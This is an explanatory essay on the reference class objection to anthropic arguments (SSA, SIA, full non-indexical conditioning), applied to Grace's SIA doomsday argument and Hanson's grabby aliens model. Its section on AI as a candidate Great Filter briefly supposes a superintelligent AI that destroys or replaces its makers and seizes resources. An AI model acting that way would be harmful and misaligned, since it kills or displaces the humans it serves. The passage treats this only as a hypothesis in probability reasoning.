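# The reference class objection to Great Filter and grabby aliens arguments

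## The Great Filter and the choice of reference class

The reference class objection is a criticism of anthropic arguments, which draw conclusions about the world from the reasoner's existence and position in space and time. Many of these arguments treat the reasoner as if they were randomly selected from a larger group, called the reference class. This class might contain all humans, all technological civilizations or every observer in the universe, and the objection is that the conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice among them. The objection is relevant to two arguments about life in space. Katja Grace argues in *SIA doomsday* that the main obstacle to humanity's expansion probably lies ahead, and Robin Hanson and coauthors (2021) infer from humanity's early arrival that fast-expanding "grabby" civilizations exist.

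### Early and late filters

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that a given piece of dead matter leads to lasting life that expands through space. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the idea in the 1990s. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and in *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) thought there was a real chance that within a million years humanity's descendants would begin to expand at close to the speed of light, first through the galaxy and then through the universe. Yet none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced such an expansion. So at least one step on the path from dead matter to such an expansion must be much harder than it looks. Hanson's list of steps, which he says is incomplete, runs from a suitable star system through self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life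 and tool-using animals to humanity's present stage, and then to a colonization explosion.

The filter is early if its hardest steps come before the stage humanity has reached, and late if they come after it. If it is late, humanity will almost certainly fail to expand, perhaps because it destroys itself. Since the whole filter must be large enough to explain an empty sky, easy steps in the past imply hard ones in the future. Signs of alien life are therefore bad news. If simple cells arose independently on Mars, that step is easy and cannot account for much of the filter. Hanson thought in 1998 that most of the filter probably lay in biological evolution, and in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (2021) he still treated the size of the remaining part as a key question.

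We can infer from the empty sky that the filter is large, and biology, astronomy and social science can help locate it, all without a reference class. We need a reference class if we instead try to locate the filter by comparing how likely one would be to find oneself at humanity's stage if the filter were early with how likely that would be if it were late.

### Sampling and self-indication

Most anthropic reasoning uses one of two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you.

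SSA and SIA assign different probabilities in a simple case. A fair coin is tossed, and a machine creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads. Everyone wakes in the dark and knows the setup. Under SSA, waking up is equally likely on either outcome, so the two-person world keeps its probability of 1/2. Under SIA, that world gets double weight, so its probability is 2/3.

Nick Bostrom, whose book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) contains the fullest discussion of reference classes, adds beards to the story. The lone person in the tails world has a black beard, while the heads world has one person with a black beard and one with a white beard. The lights come on and you see that your beard is black. You were certain to see this on tails and had a 1/2 chance of seeing it on heads. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, the probability of heads therefore drops from 1/2 to 1/3.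 Under SIA, it drops from 2/3 to 1/2.

### Too wide and too narrow

SSA needs a reference class, and the astronomer Lacki (2023) notes in *The Noonday argument* that there is no consensus on which to use. Suppose first that the class contains every human who will ever live. The Doomsday argument, whose main defender is the philosopher John Leslie, then follows almost immediately. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* considers two hypotheses, that humanity will total 200 billion people or that it will total 200 trillion. Ordinary evidence about war, disease and asteroids might suggest a 5% probability for the smaller total. About 60 billion people had lived by the start of this century, so your birth rank is possible under both hypotheses. The chance of having that particular rank is one in 200 billion under the first and one in 200 trillion under the second. Learning your rank therefore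 multiplies the odds of the smaller total by 1,000, which raises its probability from 5% to about 98%.

Similar reasoning yields conclusions about aliens. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) describes a person who expects 10<sup>12</sup> humans in all and thinks that Jupiter, if it has intelligent inhabitants, has 10<sup>16</sup> of them. Neal calculates that if the reference class includes all intelligent observers, being human cuts the odds that Jovians exist by a factor of 10,000, even if the person has never observed Jupiter.

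Including aliens in the reference class can also change what we should conclude about human extinction. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagines a million civilizations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion. You know these totals but do not know which kind humanity is. If you sample only from humans, the probability still shifts towards early extinction. If you sample from everyone, two factors of 1,000 cancel. A random observer is 1,000 times more likely to come from a large civilization than from a small one, but only one in 1,000 members of a large civilization is among its first 200 billion. The probability of early extinction therefore stays at the original 5%. Bostrom concludes that anyone applying SSA must count everyone who belongs in the class, a rule he calls the no-outsider requirement. When the mix of small and large civilizations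 is unknown, the probability shifts instead towards short-lived civilizations being common.

One could try to avoid all such results by shrinking the class to observers whose experience is indistinguishable from your own. In *Observation Selection Theory*, the book's tenth chapter, Bostrom grants that this minimal class is neat and non-arbitrary, but rejects it because of freak observers, whose evidence misleads them, for instance because random fluctuations produced a brain with false memories. Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, at 2.7 kelvin, and a rival puts it at 3.1. In a vast enough universe, both theories imply that someone observes 2.7. The minimal class contains only people with that observation, whichever theory is true, so your measurement cannot favour either one. With this class, almost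 any cosmology could be reconciled with almost any evidence.

Bostrom argues in his closing chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, that a reference class only slightly wider than the minimal one is enough to solve the problem, because most observers who differ a little from you will still have seen roughly the true value. The Doomsday argument needs a much wider class, which has to include people of the far future, who may have different concerns and perhaps different kinds of brain.

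Leslie thought that the choice of reference class did not matter much, because you could pick any class that suited your question, such as two-armed humans, as long as you adjusted the prior probabilities to match. Bostrom's counterexample uses the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are sure that this group will die out exactly when humanity does, and you give a 25% probability to that happening before 2100. You can treat yourself as a random sample from all humans or only from those who know about Crick and Watson. The two classes give different probabilities for the same event, given the same ordinary evidence. Adjusting the prior doesn't help, because they conflict whatever prior you start from.

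Leslie's approach can seem harmless in other cases, such as when a haemophiliac estimates how many haemophiliacs there will ever be. Bostrom thinks it seems harmless only because we tacitly assume that haemophiliacs will remain a steady fraction of humanity. If gene therapy might eliminate the condition, a haemophiliac has no reason to expect the therapy to succeed merely because success would make her place among all haemophiliacs more typical.

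### Bostrom's observer-moments

Bostrom's own solution applies SSA to observer-moments, which are brief segments of an observer's life, and allows different moments to use different reference classes. In the blackbeard example, the observer spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light. If all moments belong to one class, the probability of heads falls to 1/3 once the light is on, the same kind of shift as in the Doomsday argument. Bostrom instead puts the moment when the blackbeard knows their beard color in a class by itself. That class has one member whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

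This seems to break the normal rule for updating on evidence, because in the dark the same person would have given heads a 1/3 chance conditional on having a black beard. Bostrom replies that the person has by then lost information as well as gained it, since "I am now in the dark about my beard" is no longer true. His reply shows only that changing the reference class is permissible, so someone willing to accept the Doomsday argument can keep using the universal class.

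The reference class must be wider than the minimal one and, if you reject Doomsday-type results, narrower than the universal one. Irrelevant differences should not divide it. Bostrom suspects that a "subjective factor" will remain in the choice among classes that meet these conditions, and compares it to the choice of a prior, on which reasonable people also differ. Neal rejects the comparison because a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas deciding whether our modified descendants count as "human" is at most an ethical judgement. He thinks it would be strange if that judgement affected our beliefs about whether they will colonize the galaxy.

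Neal's complaint is hard to dismiss, because Bostrom's two limits conflict. In a variant of the coin example, heads creates one blackbeard and 999 whitebeards, and tails creates a thousand blackbeards. If the reasoning in the freak-observer case is sound, a blackbeard should strongly favour tails. But if blackbeards in the light have a class to themselves, as in the original example, their probability for heads is still 1/2. Getting both examples right by Bostrom's standards requires a narrow class in the original and a wide one in the variant, and it is hard to see a reason for the difference apart from the answers themselves.

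### How the class cancels under SIA

If you add SIA to SSA, the choice stops mattering. Neal's derivation is short. Let C be the reference class and D the set of observers who have exactly your evidence, and write |C| and |D| for the numbers of each that a hypothesis implies. SIA multiplies the prior probability of the hypothesis by |C|. SSA then multiplies it by |D|/|C|, the chance that a random member of the class has your evidence. Together:

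prior × |C| × (|D| / |C|) = prior × |D|

The size of the class cancels out, and dividing by the total over all hypotheses gives the final probability. This derivation requires C to contain everyone who shares your evidence. If C leaves some of them out, the product counts only those it includes, and the result again depends on where the boundary of the class is drawn. "SIA" usually means both steps together, and "SSA" means the sampling step alone.

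The table shows the probability of heads for someone who has just seen a black beard in the original coin example. The last row adds ten onlookers who exist whichever way the coin falls.

| Reference class | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbeards only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everyone the machine creates | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Those people and ten onlookers | 11/23 | 1/2 |

The Doomsday shift also disappears under SIA. SIA raises the odds of the 200-trillion-person hypothesis by a factor of 1,000, and learning your birth rank lowers them by the same factor.

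Neal also has a test that SIA passes and SSA with narrow classes fails. In a variant of his example, the same coin creates one person in blue on tails and two on heads. Two people in green exist in either case, and each person in blue shares a room with one of them. A person in blue who samples only from people in blue was certain to have company, and so gives heads 1/2. The person in green in the same room samples only from people in green, reasons that half of them would be alone on tails and none would be on heads, and gives heads 2/3. The two disagree even though they have the same information and can talk to each other. Under SSA, they can agree on 3/5 by using a class that contains them both. Under SIA, both say 2/3 from the start. This gives a defender of SSA some reason to prefer wide classes.

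SIA is biased towards worlds with more observers, which Bostrom illustrates with the Presumptuous Philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the options to two theories that are equally plausible on the evidence. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. If one theory implies a finite universe and the other an infinite one, SIA assigns probability one to the infinite universe. Bostrom rejects SIA for these reasons.

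Giving up SIA does not remove the presumption, however. Lacki points out that the Doomsday argument is just as presumptuous in the opposite direction. It can produce odds of more than 10<sup>40</sup> to one against large populations, so someone who discovered a galaxy-spanning society would have to conclude that scientists had faked the data.

Neal partly defends SIA's preference for theories with more observers. He thinks it may well be right when the theories agree on the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers populate it, but he finds no clear answer when they differ in size. Hypotheses about the Great Filter mostly differ in density, since they disagree about how many planets in the same universe reach a given stage. The Presumptuous Philosopher is therefore a weaker objection to using SIA on the filter than to using it on cosmology in general.

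### Reasoning without a class

Neal's preferred rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), has no reference class because it doesn't treat you as a random draw from a group. Instead, you condition on the fact that someone exists with exactly your memories and evidence, including trivial details. The rule is "non-indexical" because you leave out the further fact that this someone is you.

Suppose each observer has a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories. If a hypothesis implies N observers who might have had them, the chance that at least one does is nearly N × ε. Conditioning on your memories therefore favors hypotheses in proportion to N, much as SIA does. Neal illustrates this with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely initially. A subject who conditions on every personal detail should assign a probability of *n*/210 to there being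 *n* subjects, which is about 0.5% for one subject and 9.5% for twenty.

FNC therefore also faces the Presumptuous Philosopher problem. It also requires a universe small enough that an exact duplicate of you is unlikely. The observable universe is easily small enough. Neal estimates that there are roughly 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories, but perhaps only 10<sup>42</sup> observers in the observable universe even if every star had inhabited planets. But in an infinite universe, someone with your memories would exist under nearly any theory, and the freak-observer problem would return. Neal applies FNC to finite cases, including an estimate of how common intelligent species are.

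### Two complaints about arbitrariness

The objection that a reference class is arbitrary combines two claims, that the conclusion changes with the class and that nothing justifies choosing one class over another. The objection threatens an inference only if both claims are true.

In Bostrom's example of two million civilizations, the result depends on the reference class, but the choice of class isn't arbitrary. Sampling from humans gives a 98% chance of early extinction and sampling from everyone gives 5%, but you know that the other civilizations exist and what they are like, which is a reason to include them. In the case of freak observers, nobody can say exactly where the class should end, but every reasonable class wider than the minimal one gives the same result. Bostrom regards this robustness as a hallmark of scientific objectivity. Some prior probabilities would lead a person to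 deny that the moon is smaller than the Earth, but nobody worries about them because no reasonable person has them. Contrived reference classes should be disregarded for the same reason.

Under SIA or FNC the first complaint does not arise, so the objection has force only against inferences that rest on SSA alone. The Doomsday argument is the clearest example. Neal estimates that redrawing the boundary of "human" to include extinct relatives or the great apes could easily change its probabilities by a factor of ten. In his main example the argument lowers the odds of colonizing the galaxy from even to 1 in 1,000, so colonization would still be unlikely after a tenfold correction. But he also asks why the unit should be a person and not an intellectual community. Modern communications have merged the many communities of the past into one. A collapse would split it up again, while a civilization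 able to colonize the galaxy would probably stay in contact. If you sample from communities, belonging to the present one therefore raises the probability of colonization instead of lowering it.

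## Grace's argument that the filter lies ahead, and what it implies for AI

Grace's argument uses SIA, so the choice of reference class should not affect it. *SIA doomsday*, which appeared on the blog Meteuphoric in March 2010, concludes that most of the Great Filter is probably ahead of us, even if the steps behind us look about as hard as the steps to come. If the filter is late, many planets reach humanity's stage, whereas few do if it is early. A late filter therefore puts more observers in our position, which makes it more probable under SIA.

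### Three planets and three stages

Grace illustrates the argument with three possible worlds, each containing three planets that can pass through three stages. Humanity is at the middle stage, and the last stage is expansion through space. The worlds differ only in where the filter is, and they start out equally likely. In each world, one planet reaches the last stage, because we see nobody out there but have no reason to think expansion is impossible.

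| Position of the filter | Planets reaching the first stage | Planets reaching our stage | Planets reaching the last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

SIA multiplies the probability of each world by its population, which gives odds of 3:5:7. We are at the middle stage, so we then multiply by the share of each world's observers who are at that stage (1/3, 1/5 and 3/7), which changes the odds to 1:1:3. Together, the two steps raise the probability of a late filter from 33% to 60%. With a realistic number of planets, an enormous number would replace the 3.

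Grace's post does not apply SSA to the diagram, which would mean leaving out the multiplication by population. If the reference class includes all three stages, only the shares 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 count, and the probability of a late filter is 45%. If the class includes only the middle stage, every member is in our position in every world, so our position is not evidence for any of them and the probability stays at 33%.

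The next table adds other classes and larger worlds. With a million planets per world, one planet still reaches the last stage. The final column also gives that planet a trillion observers at the last stage, whereas everywhere else a planet counts as one observer per stage.

| Rule and reference class | Late filter, three planets | Late filter, a million planets | Late filter, a million planets and a trillion expanders |
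|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, our stage only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, first stage and ours | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| SSA, our stage and the last | 43% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| SSA, all stages | 45% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| SIA | 60% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

None of these classes makes a late filter less likely than it was before we updated. But under SSA, the class determines how far we should update towards a late filter, from not at all to near certainty. The final column shows why it matters whether the class includes the expanders. Any class that includes them has about a trillion members in every world, so dividing by the size of the class affects every world about equally, and SSA gives almost the same answer as SIA.

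Grace's honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), applied SSA, SIA and FNC to a general model of the filter. SIA and FNC reliably implied that we have underestimated the risk of extinction, while the results under SSA varied. In general, SSA makes large future steps and small past steps more likely, but only for steps between stages that are at least partly in the reference class. The diagram shows the same pattern, where if the class contains the first stage and ours, the world with its filter between those stages becomes less likely and the other two worlds remain equally likely. A class of human-like beings might include both us and similar people who have survived many more dangers. SSA would then make large steps between us and them more likely, without changing the probability of a large step at the origin of life.

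Grace concludes that we should raise our expectation of extinction as long as we are confident that one of the three principles is correct. That is slightly too strong for SSA, because using a reference class restricted to our own stage does not change that expectation.

SIA cancels the Doomsday argument but leads to a doomsday argument of its own. The Doomsday argument compares worlds that differ only in how many people come after you, whereas hypotheses about the filter also differ in how many observers are in your position. SIA gives more weight to worlds with more of these observers, and nothing cancels that extra weight.

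### How large the shift is

The effect can overwhelm a very confident prior. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu quotes an example from Grace's thesis. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter is ahead, and you otherwise expect the future part to stop at most nine in ten civilizations. After applying SIA, you should be fairly confident that half the filter is ahead. If the whole filter lets through one star in 10<sup>21</sup>, half of it, counted in orders of magnitude, lets through about one in 30 billion. With that half in the future, there would be at least three billion times as many civilizations at our stage as under the alternatives, which outweighs the billion-to-one prior.

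Xu also considers someone who is sure that only one star in 10<sup>10</sup> produces an expanding civilization, but doesn't know how much of that rarity comes from the difficulty of reaching our stage and how much from the difficulty of expanding afterwards. If every order of magnitude is equally likely initially, SIA assigns 90% probability to more than a tenth of all stars reaching our stage, in which case almost none of those civilizations would go on to expand. Observations of the sky rule out civilizations being that common, so SIA raises the estimated number only as far as is compatible with our not having noticed any.

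Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, built that limit into a cosmological model. Civilizations at the human stage arise at random through space at an unknown rate γ. A fraction q of them expand in all directions at speed v and occupy every galaxy they reach. The share of space that is still empty today is e<sup>−γqv³s</sup>, where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe and of planet formation. The number of civilizations in our position is proportional to γ times that share. Since γ is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, they give it a prior proportional to 1/γ. Summing over all values of γ gives:

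∫ γ × e<sup>−γqv³s</sup> × (1/γ) dγ = 1/(qv³s)

The prior for q is therefore divided by q, and the prior for v by v³. If few civilizations expand, or if they expand slowly, many can arise without filling the space in which others might appear. For example, someone who starts out equally confident in q = 50% and q = 1% should end up 98% confident in the lower figure. The effect on speed is stronger, so someone who starts out equally confident in maximum speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light should end up 99.9% confident in the slower one.

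The reference class cancels out in this model too. Olson and Ord point out that the total number of observers is probably impossible to estimate, because members of vast civilizations in the distant future would presumably make up most of it. But the calculation requires only the number of observers with evidence like ours.

If every civilization has to survive several independent dangers before it can expand, the model makes each danger look worse. A survey of the sky that found no expanding civilizations would not reverse the shift in q, though a perfect survey would restore the original estimate of v. The pessimism about q disappears only if humanity succeeds in expanding, because that success is more likely if q is high, which cancels the shift toward low q. The same reasoning predicts a low maximum speed, so Olson and Ord suggest that if very fast spacecraft begin to look practical,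 that would count against the prediction about survival as well.

Neal had already obtained a much milder result with FNC in 2006. In Neal's model, p is the probability that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes. Other intelligent species become more common in proportion to p. They might prevent your existence by colonizing Earth, or contradict your memories by making themselves known. A factor f measures how likely each species is to do so, and V reflects how many places and times could have produced such a species. The expected number of interfering species is fpV, so:

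P(someone with your memories exists) = p × e<sup>−fpV</sup>

For a given f, this is largest when fpV = 1. FNC therefore favours life being common, up to the point where we would expect about one other species to have interfered. A low f allows life to be more common, which is bad news because f depends partly on whether technological civilizations avoid destroying themselves. Neal gave one such component of f a prior mean of 11.1%. Conditioning on your existence lowers it to 9.7% when V is 0.1, 9.3% when V is 1 and 8.9% when V is 10.

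The fall from 11.1% to 8.9% is small. The result differs from Grace's example because the priors differ. Neal's prior for f as a whole spans a factor of about 1,000, and the prior for the single component is much narrower, so it gives little probability to an obstacle that stops nearly every civilization. Olson and Ord would also find no shift for someone already certain that civilizations are too rare to fill much of space. Under SIA and FNC, you do not have to choose a reference class, but the answer still depends heavily on your priors about the origin of life and the survival of civilizations.

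### Objections about numbers, time and place

Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, then objected that it does not work as presented. SIA favours worlds with many civilizations in our position, but those worlds need not have late filters. In one of Armstrong's examples, a late filter has a prior probability of 90%. Crowded worlds are twice as likely as sparse ones if the filter is early, but only half as likely as sparse ones if it is late. Applying SIA lowers the probability of a late filter to 88%.

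Grace replied that SIA still favours a late filter among worlds of any given size, and that one could hide the effect of ordinary evidence in the same way. Suppose one urn holds only odd-numbered balls and another holds both odd and even ones. If someone draws number 17, that favours the odd urn, unless you assume that people draw more balls from the mixed one. This seems a good answer, because although Armstrong's example is coherent, there is no obvious reason to expect a universe with an early filter to have more planets.

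Armstrong's point about time is harder to dismiss. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and finding many civilizations at our stage today would not prove that earlier ones failed. Perhaps life takes the same several billion years everywhere, and the galaxy is now full of civilizations like ours with no filter ahead of them. SIA would favour that world as well. However, the timing would have to be very uniform. If civilizations were nearly as common ten million years ago as they are today, some of them have had time to spread across the galaxy and have not done so. Olson and Ord's model accounts for the date of our arrival and still divides the prior by q.

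*[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised a different objection, which was later withdrawn. The objection is that you know so much about Earth, including its history, chemistry and distance from the sun, that no one on another planet in the observable universe shares your evidence. Every hypothesis that includes you therefore seems to include exactly one person in your position, whether or not the galaxy is full of other civilizations, so SIA should not favor any of these hypotheses over another.

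The mistake was to assume your existence on Earth before comparing the hypotheses. Suppose there are four planets, and that an early filter leaves life on one of them while a late filter leaves life on all four. The probability that Earth has life is 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so your existence favours the late filter by four to one. The argument doesn't require aliens to resemble you. Other planets matter only because whatever makes life easy or hard there probably does the same here, as in Neal's model.

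### Simulated observers

Xu, whose post draws on interviews with Carl Shulman, accepts the logic of Grace's argument for the sake of discussion but thinks it leaves out most of the observers who could be us. An expanding civilization might run computer simulations of people at our stage of history. If it produced a trillion times as many such people per galaxy as a late-filter world contains, SIA would favour expansion with simulations over a late filter by a trillion to one. SIA would then imply that we are probably simulated, but it would not strongly support either answer to whether unsimulated civilizations face a late filter.

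This reply again raises the question of who belongs in the reference class. The class cancels out under SIA only if it includes everyone who shares your evidence, and people disagree about whether a simulation could have experiences. But this is a question about minds rather than an arbitrary choice of group, and doubt about it does little to help Grace's argument. Even if you thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that such simulations are possible and conscious, trillion-to-one odds would still be a million to one. Tristan Cook, whose model appears in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, likewise finds that SIA does not imply doom once simulations are included.

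A defender of Grace can answer that if we assume we are not simulated, we can exclude simulated observers and the original argument applies again. We may want to focus on that case, because our choices probably matter more if we are not simulated. If we are simulated, our prospects of reaching the stars may be no better. Simulating an interstellar civilization in detail would take far more computation than simulating an early one, so most simulations would probably stop before that stage. Xu's reply therefore undermines the conclusion that civilizations in general tend to fail, but it gives us little reason to be more optimistic about our own future.

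### AI as a candidate filter

A catastrophe can be terrible for humanity without being part of the Great Filter. In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, Grace gives the example of a superintelligent AI that destroys its makers. Such an AI would presumably be better than its makers at colonizing space, so it cannot explain why space looks empty. SIA makes late filters more likely but does not make this kind of AI catastrophe more likely, so Grace infers that we should worry less about AI, relative to other risks, than we otherwise would. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012) makes the same point about "unfriendly" AI and adds that no such AI from elsewhere has wiped us out.

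*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* goes further and concludes that AI is not very dangerous. It argues that unless we are unique, some limit probably stops civilizations before an AI can consume resources without bound. But if the filter is early, perhaps nobody within sight has ever built an AI, and the sky would look empty however dangerous AI is. So the argument works only if many civilizations have reached our stage. SIA supports that premise, but someone who rejects SIA and thinks that life is rare learns almost nothing about AI from the empty sky.

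Under SSA, the probability of an AI takeover can depend on whether artificial minds belong in the reference class. Suppose humanity will either grow to 200 trillion people or end at 200 billion when an AI replaces it and creates 200 trillion minds of its own. If only humans are in the class, our early position favours the AI takeover by 1,000 to one, as in the Doomsday argument. If the AI's minds count too, both futures contain about the same number of observers, and the shift almost disappears.

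Under SIA, the remaining candidates for a future filter are catastrophes that leave nothing expanding and are close to universal and permanent. Hanson argues in *Two Types of Future Filters* that most disasters would only cause a delay. Earth should remain habitable for another 1.5 billion years, and even the loss of most multicellular life would probably leave complex cells and sex intact, so something as advanced as humans could evolve again. Hanson therefore also takes seriously the possibility of a world government that prevents expansion for as long as life survives. By the same reasoning, an AI that wrecked civilization and then broke down might cause only a delay, while one that permanently enforced a ban on expansion would be a filter.

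In other proposals, AI acts as a filter by stopping expansion. Ivliev (2026) discusses two of these in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Michael Garrett suggests that rapid AI development may destroy civilizations before they are established on several planets, and Sergey Popov suggests that rational AI advisers would see no point in galactic expansion. Ivliev doubts that every AI would refuse to expand. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and probes at that speed could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Sending backups to other stars would therefore take little energy and protect against disaster at home.

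Such expansion might also be hard to see. Ivliev expects small, long-dormant probes that use little energy and leave living planets alone. If so, a sky without giant engineering projects does not rule out expanding machines. This weakens the case for a deadly late filter. Suppose you initially give a 60% chance to civilizations being rare, 20% to their being common and expanding visibly, 10% to their being common and expanding quietly, and 10% to their being common and almost always dying out. Ruling out visible expansion raises the probability of the last possibility to 12.5%. If SIA then all but eliminates the possibility that civilizations are rare, dying out and quiet expansion each get about 50%. SIA does not change their relative odds, because both allow many civilizations like ours to arise.

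Ivliev nevertheless thinks that no old civilization with this ability arose close enough to reach us, since even quiet expansion should have left probes in or near the Solar System. The absence of known probes is still weak evidence, because searches for alien artifacts have barely begun. But the machines would expand quietly only if they were restrained, and an AI that destroyed its makers to take their resources would have little reason to spare other stars or other living planets. Grace's argument therefore excludes that kind of AI, but not one that expands cautiously.

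## Why humanity looks early among civilizations

Unlike Grace's argument, which is about how many civilizations reach humanity's stage, the case for grabby civilizations starts from when they reach it. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that humanity arose much sooner than most civilizations would if nothing cut off later arrivals. They infer that grabby civilizations will cut them off. These civilizations expand fast, last a long time, visibly change the space they control and stop new civilizations from arising there. This inference relies on a form of SSA, so the choice of reference class can change its conclusion.

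### The hard-steps rule

The argument builds on a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Suppose life must pass n hard steps in order before a civilization can appear. The expected waiting time for each hard step, written a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on, is far longer than the time T for which the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them in time is then roughly:

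T<sup>n</sup> / (n! × a<sub>1</sub> × a<sub>2</sub> × … × a<sub>n</sub>)

The chance of success grows as T<sup>n</sup>. Nobody knows the waiting times, but they don't affect the exponent. Doubling the available time doubles the chance if there is one hard step and multiplies it by 64 if there are six. Cancer researchers use the same model, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous. The timing of the disease confirms the power law.

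The model also gives a way to estimate n. On the few planets that complete every hard step, each step takes about T/(n+1) on average, however difficult it is, and about the same amount of time remains after the last one. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left of a habitable period of about 5.4 billion, which suggests about four hard steps. Life appeared within about the first 0.4 billion years, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

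### Humanity's percentile

To find when civilizations arise in the universe as a whole, Hanson and colleagues add up the chances over stars born at different dates b:

arrivals at date t ∝ ∫ S(b) × (t − b)<sup>n−1</sup> × F(t − b) db

Here S(b) is the rate at which suitable stars form, t − b is the age of their planets at date t, and F is the share of planets still habitable at that age. The exponent is n − 1 because the formula gives new arrivals at each date, not the running total.

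How early humanity looks depends most on how long planets stay habitable. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and the smallest red dwarfs can shine for some 20 trillion years. Under the hard-steps rule with six steps, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as Earth is a trillion times as likely to produce a civilization. Nobody knows whether planets stay habitable for that long, so Hanson and colleagues calculate humanity's percentile for many possible limits on planet lifetime.

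| Hard steps | Longest habitable lifetime | Share of civilizations that arise before today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | under 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | under 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | under 8.4%, or under 12.4% if heavier stars are more habitable |
| 2 or more | over 1 trillion years | under 1% |

Being in the first tenth of civilizations is a mild coincidence. Humanity looks extremely early only if some planets stay habitable for much longer than Earth.

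### Grabby civilizations as a deadline

In the grabby aliens model, grabby civilizations arise at random, with a probability that rises as a power of the time since the Big Bang. Each expands in all directions at the same speed until it meets another. Once they fill the universe, no room is left for new civilizations to appear. The vast number that would otherwise have arisen later on long-lived planets never do, so humanity's date is no longer unusually early.

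The model has three parameters. The exponent comes from the estimated number of hard steps. The overall rate comes from humanity's date, assuming that humanity is equally likely to have any percentile rank among the birth dates of grabby civilizations. Hanson and colleagues think our date is informative even if we never become grabby, just as knowing how high you could jump on a planet lets you estimate its gravity even if you never jump.

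The third parameter, expansion speed, is estimated from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see huge regions under their control. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so any close enough for us to see would probably control our part of space already. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit poorly with our seeing none.

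Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

Humanity's earliness alone would favour any deadline for civilizations to appear, whether or not aliens impose it. Tristan Cook notes in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* that humanity's date would also be typical if the universe ended in five billion years.

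### Counting each civilization once

The assumption that humanity is equally likely to have any rank treats it as a random draw from a list on which each civilization appears once, however many members it has. Steven Byrnes asked on the forum LessWrong where this rule came from, since it seemed to match neither SSA nor SIA. Cook answered that it amounts to SSA with a reference class of observers in civilizations that are not yet grabby, if each of these civilizations has roughly the same number of observers. Byrnes also found it inconsistent that Hanson rejects the Doomsday argument, which applies the same reasoning to individual humans.

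How early we look depends on whether civilizations have equal numbers of members. Suppose 10% of civilizations arise by today. If later ones have ten times as many members on average, only about 1% of observers belong to civilizations as early as ours. If later ones have a tenth as many, perhaps because dim stars support less life, the figure is 53% and we are not early. Cook suggested that only observers who share some detail of our position, such as living about 80 years after the invention of computers, should count as being in it. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, because populous civilizations still make up more of the reference class.

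One of the paper's coauthors defended the rule by imagining that civilizations each predict the distance to their nearest grabby neighbour and later compare their predictions. If the aim is for as many civilizations as possible to predict well, each should count once. But this argument assumes one prediction per civilization. If every person made a prediction, the same reasoning would mean counting each person once. *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* also objects to sampling whole civilizations and reasons from individual sentient beings instead.

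### Cook's charge of two reference classes

Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues switch reference classes partway through their paper. When they estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's remaining time, they implicitly compare us with observers on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth, but when they judge how early we are, they compare us with all civilizations, including any on planets that stay habitable for trillions of years.

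Sampling only from Earth-like planets would remove most of humanity's apparent earliness. These planets have to produce their civilizations within about five billion years, and star formation is declining, so nearly all of their civilizations will appear within the next 50 billion years. The paper's main calculation assumes that the formation of suitable stars peaks 12 billion years after the Big Bang, which means about 20% of them formed before the Sun. If civilizations on such planets take about as long to appear as ours did, humanity is at about the 20th percentile. If the formation of suitable stars instead followed the same timeline as star formation in general, which peaked at 4 billion years, humanity is at the 67th percentile, or slightly late.

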